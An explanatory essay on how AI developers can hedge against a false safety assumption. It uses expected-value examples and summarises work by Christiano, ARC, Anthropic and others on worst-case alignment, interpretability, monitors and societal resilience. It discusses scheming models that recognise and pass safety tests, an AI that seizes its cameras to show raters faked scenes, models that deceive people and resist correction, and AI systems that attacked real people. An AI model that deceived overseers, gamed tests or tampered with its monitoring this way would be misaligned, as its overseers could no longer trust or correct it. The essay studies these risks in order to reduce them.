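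According to the OECD, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. AI developers may lack the chance to learn. If an assumption will be just as uncertain in a year, waiting until then gives the developer no information about it, though the developer may be able to use the time in other ways, such as preparing for failure.

Waiting can also close off options. Pollution that builds up while a government delays action is hard to remove, although money the government spends early on cleaner factories cannot be recovered either. Economists have found no simple rule for such cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for keeping options open applies more widely than economists had recognised, and that it holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more options open. The case can fail when people are very reluctant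 to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### A worked example

Imagine a developer that sees a 70% chance that its oversight method will work on its next system. Success is worth 100 and failure costs 200, in invented units that cover the effects on everyone. If the developer commits to the system without protection, the average result is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

It could instead hedge, for example by strictly limiting what the system can reach and rehearsing how to shut it down. Suppose this costs 15 and reduces the loss from 200 to 40. The average is then

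0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 − 15 = 43.

The developer could also spend 20 waiting for a perfect test and abandon the system if it fails. The average payoff is then 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50.

| Choice | Result if the method works | Result if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Hedge | 85 | −55 | 43 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 80 | −20 | 50 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

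The hedge always loses 15 but prevents a loss of 160 if the method fails, so it is better than committing unless the chance of failure is below 15/160, or about 9%. A developer would need to be more than about 91% confident that its oversight method will work to skip the hedge.

Overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution here. If the developer believes the chance is 95% when the evidence supports only 70%, it will commit and give up 33 compared with hedging. If 95% is right and it hedges anyway, it gives up only 7. People buy insurance, which Dewar calls a classic hedging action, for much the same reason.

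### When the test can miss a bad system

Let q be the chance that a bad system passes the test. The average payoff from waiting is then 50 − 60q, because 30% of systems are bad and a bad system that passes still causes a loss of 200. The hedge is better when q exceeds 7/60, or about 12%.

The invented scheming test used earlier does not meet that standard. Honest models passed it 95% of the time, and schemers passed 20% of the time even if they never recognised it. With those figures, and the same 70% confidence, waiting averages

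0.7 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 34.5.

If schemers recognise the test 90% of the time, they pass it 92% of the time. The average then falls to −8.7, so the developer would do better to build nothing than to wait for that test and trust it.

A poor test can still be worth running if it uses few resources and the developer also hedges. Suppose a test misses half of all bad systems and running it reduces the payoff by 5. Relying on the test alone gives an average payoff of 35. Running it first, then hedging if the system passes, gives about 46, slightly more than hedging without a test. If running the test reduced the payoff by 20 instead, it would not be worth adding to the hedge.

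Competition reduces the value of waiting, just as a fallible test does. Suppose there is a chance r that a rival releases an equally risky, unhedged system while the developer waits for a perfect test. The world then gets 10, the average result of committing, minus the 20 already spent, or −10. Waiting averages 50(1 − r) − 10r, which is 50 − 60r. A 12% chance of being overtaken is enough to make hedging now the better choice. But the risk of being overtaken does not justify going ahead without a hedge.

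### How bad failure would be

In the example, the loss from failure is only twice the gain from success. Many people who worry about AI think the loss could be far greater. The next table keeps the 70% chance of success and still assumes that the hedge removes 80% of the loss.

| Cost of failure | Commit | Hedge | Wait for a test that misses 5% of bad systems | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
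| 200 | 10 | 43 | 47 | 50 |
| 1,000 | −230 | −5 | 35 | 50 |
| 10,000 | −2,930 | −545 | −100 | 50 |

If the damage from a bad system is set at 10,000, the developer should not build the system unless its test misses fewer than about 1.7% of bad systems. Much of the disagreement between people who want a ban and people who want careful development could come from the different values they give this damage. A hedge that leaves a fifth of the damage is adequate against a serious accident, but not against damage so large that a fifth of it would still be a catastrophe.

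The decision also depends on whose losses count. If the company receives the full benefit of 100 but bears only a quarter of any loss, it averages 55 by committing, 52 by hedging and 50 by waiting for a perfect test. Its managers could therefore commit, which is the worst of the three options for the world, even if they calculate correctly and agree with everyone else about the risk. Rules that make companies hedge, or make them liable for more of the harm, would change that choice without first settling whether the assumption is true.

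### Designs that work in the worst case

A developer could avoid some of this gamble with a method that works whether or not the hopeful assumption holds. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described how to look for one in a 2021 essay, *My research methodology*. The aim is to avoid what the essay calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals for avoiding it depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, whatever those facts turn out to be. The methods must also be competitive, since developers might not use a safe method that made their systems much worse.

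The work alternates between proposing a method and inventing a story in which it fails. One simple method trains an AI to predict what its cameras will show after each action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show a fake scene that looks better than any real future. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the method because the story is plausible.

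Christiano also describes how debate and similar forms of scalable oversight could fail. The AI may have learned how the world works through a search too large to divide into pieces that AI assistants could check. It could then predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. People who refused to use those predictions would fall behind competitors, and people who used them could not tell whether a plan involved hidden tampering with the cameras.

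The stories also have to withstand scrutiny. Christiano rejected one about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. But a less extreme version seemed to withstand scrutiny, so the method it was used against still needed repair.

This approach lets researchers work quickly on paper without having to know what future AI will look like. If it succeeded, it would raise the chance that a method works on the target system even when test results do not carry over (b in the earlier formula). In the example there, raising b from 10% to 80% would lift the overall chance of success from about 70% to just over 90%.

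But the worst case is a much harder standard, and Christiano accepts that it may be impossible to meet. He puts the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25–50%. Even then, he expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof. Nobody can list every plausible story, so the developer would still be assuming that researchers had not overlooked one. Researchers would also have to measure some things by experiment, such as whether the safe method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the unsafe one. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming, so he recommends doing theoretical and practical work in parallel.

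ARC has since turned this outlook into a technical programme. Its guiding rule, according to Winer (2026) in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, low error on 100 random inputs would not count as evidence of low error in general. ARC wants to use the network's structure to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for an example, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

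Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a test on 100 million random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Once many people use the model, it could receive such an input within days.

ARC's method might also work on a model that hides its intentions, because it does not rely on watching the model behave. Winer describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire. Checking each neuron separately would not be enough, since deception could come from how the neurons interact.

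So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does. Its accuracy is guaranteed only on average across networks with random weights, whereas real models develop structure during training. ARC still needs tools for detecting that structure as it forms, a way to handle realistic inputs, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants. Even then, the estimate would depend on a description of the situations the target system will face. This programme might eventually make the scheming assumption testable, but a developer cannot plan on having the test by a particular date.

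### Covering easy and hard scenarios

Another way to depend less on one assumption is to fund work that would help under several. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it wanted research that covered a wide range of scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques would be enough to align AI; in intermediate ones, alignment would take substantial further work; and in pessimistic ones, it would be impossible. Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each was. It hoped later evidence would show which scenario was real, so it wanted better ways to measure safety as well as to achieve it.

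The good behaviour of current models fits both the optimistic scenario and a harder one in which serious problems appear later, so it does not show which is real. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, was one of the bets on the harder scenarios. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and fully explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also does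 some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons are based on existing problems. Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, and investigators need to know what models were "thinking" when they attacked real people and systems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses tools for this translation in its monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

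In the worked example, these tools are more useful as a hedge than as a test. Reducing q from 60% to 30% would raise the value of waiting from 14 to 32, still below the 43 from hedging, so the developer's choice would not change. But if better monitors caught misbehaviour early enough to halve the remaining loss, from 40 to 20, the value of hedging would rise from 43 to 49. The older research was less likely to succeed but offered a larger gain, because a full understanding of a model could bring q close to zero. Anthropic has moved effort from a possible future test of the scheming assumption towards limiting the damage if the assumption is false. This is a sensible response to attacks that have already happened, but it leaves the company less protected if only a deep understanding would be enough.

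*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a broader criticism of the same kind. It argues that Anthropic is well suited to problems that are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. A portfolio meant to cover very hard scenarios has to include something that would help in them.

### Resilience

The measures so far all act on the AI system or its developer. A society can also prepare to withstand harm from AI. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for this when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they favour a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central.

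They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a plan that depends on every model being aligned, or on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, will eventually fail. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks would help against attacks by a scheming model, by criminals using an honest model, or by people without any AI.

This makes resilience different from many other hedges. A system capable enough to defeat its overseers may also get past the limits on its access, in which case the plan and the hedge fail together. In the worked example, suppose that when the assumption fails, the hedge works with probability w and otherwise does nothing. Its value then falls from 43 to 48w − 5, which is still better than committing if w is above about 31%. An unreliable hedge can therefore be worth building, but a developer with several unreliable hedges should prefer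 ones that would fail for different reasons.

Resilience also rests on an untested assumption. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of AI progress will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own research, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If they are right about the pace, institutions will have time to adapt. But if a superintelligence could overcome those limits quickly, better hospitals and more secure software might make little difference. Resilience is therefore a good hedge against many serious failures, though it may not protect against the fastest and most extreme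 ones.

Resilience may also be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is a very large sum for any area of AI safety, but how much it helps will depend on what the foundation counts as resilience and whether the money produces working defences.

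### Does hedging spread effort too thin?

Hedges use people and money that could go towards making the main plan work. A company that puts a few researchers on every scenario may have no team large enough to solve any of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose to concentrate its efforts a year before Anthropic's announcement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it reported that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. It planned to choose problems that suited its particular strengths and to measure its progress by experiment.

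Whether to put every researcher on one assumption depends on how much a small team can achieve. Suppose a company has ten researchers and thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is moderately hard and a 30% chance that it is very hard, and each case needs different research. Ten people working on the case that turns out to be true have an 80% chance of success, and a team must be four times as large to double its chance. If all ten work on the moderate case, the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. Moving two of them to the very hard case raises it to 61%, because the first few people on a problem add more than the last few. But if a team of fewer than five has no chance of success, the same move lowers the overall chance to 50%.

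The objection is therefore strong for research that needs a large team, and weak for hedges that are cheap or that other people can provide. The developer also has to weigh it against the size of the loss. In the worked example, the oversight method has a 70% chance of working. If paying for the hedge distracted the developer and lowered that chance, hedging would still beat committing as long as the chance stayed above about 46%. Few hedges that cost 15 would lower it that much.

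Organisations can also specialise, so that the field covers more scenarios than any one team does. ARC can work on the worst case while Anthropic improves its monitors and Kapoor and colleagues study institutions. This works only if the teams don't all make the same choice. For example, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from trying to understand networks completely, each for good reasons. A funder that supports several teams can more easily notice than any of them when researchers have stopped working on a scenario, and can more easily pay for a team large enough to work on it.
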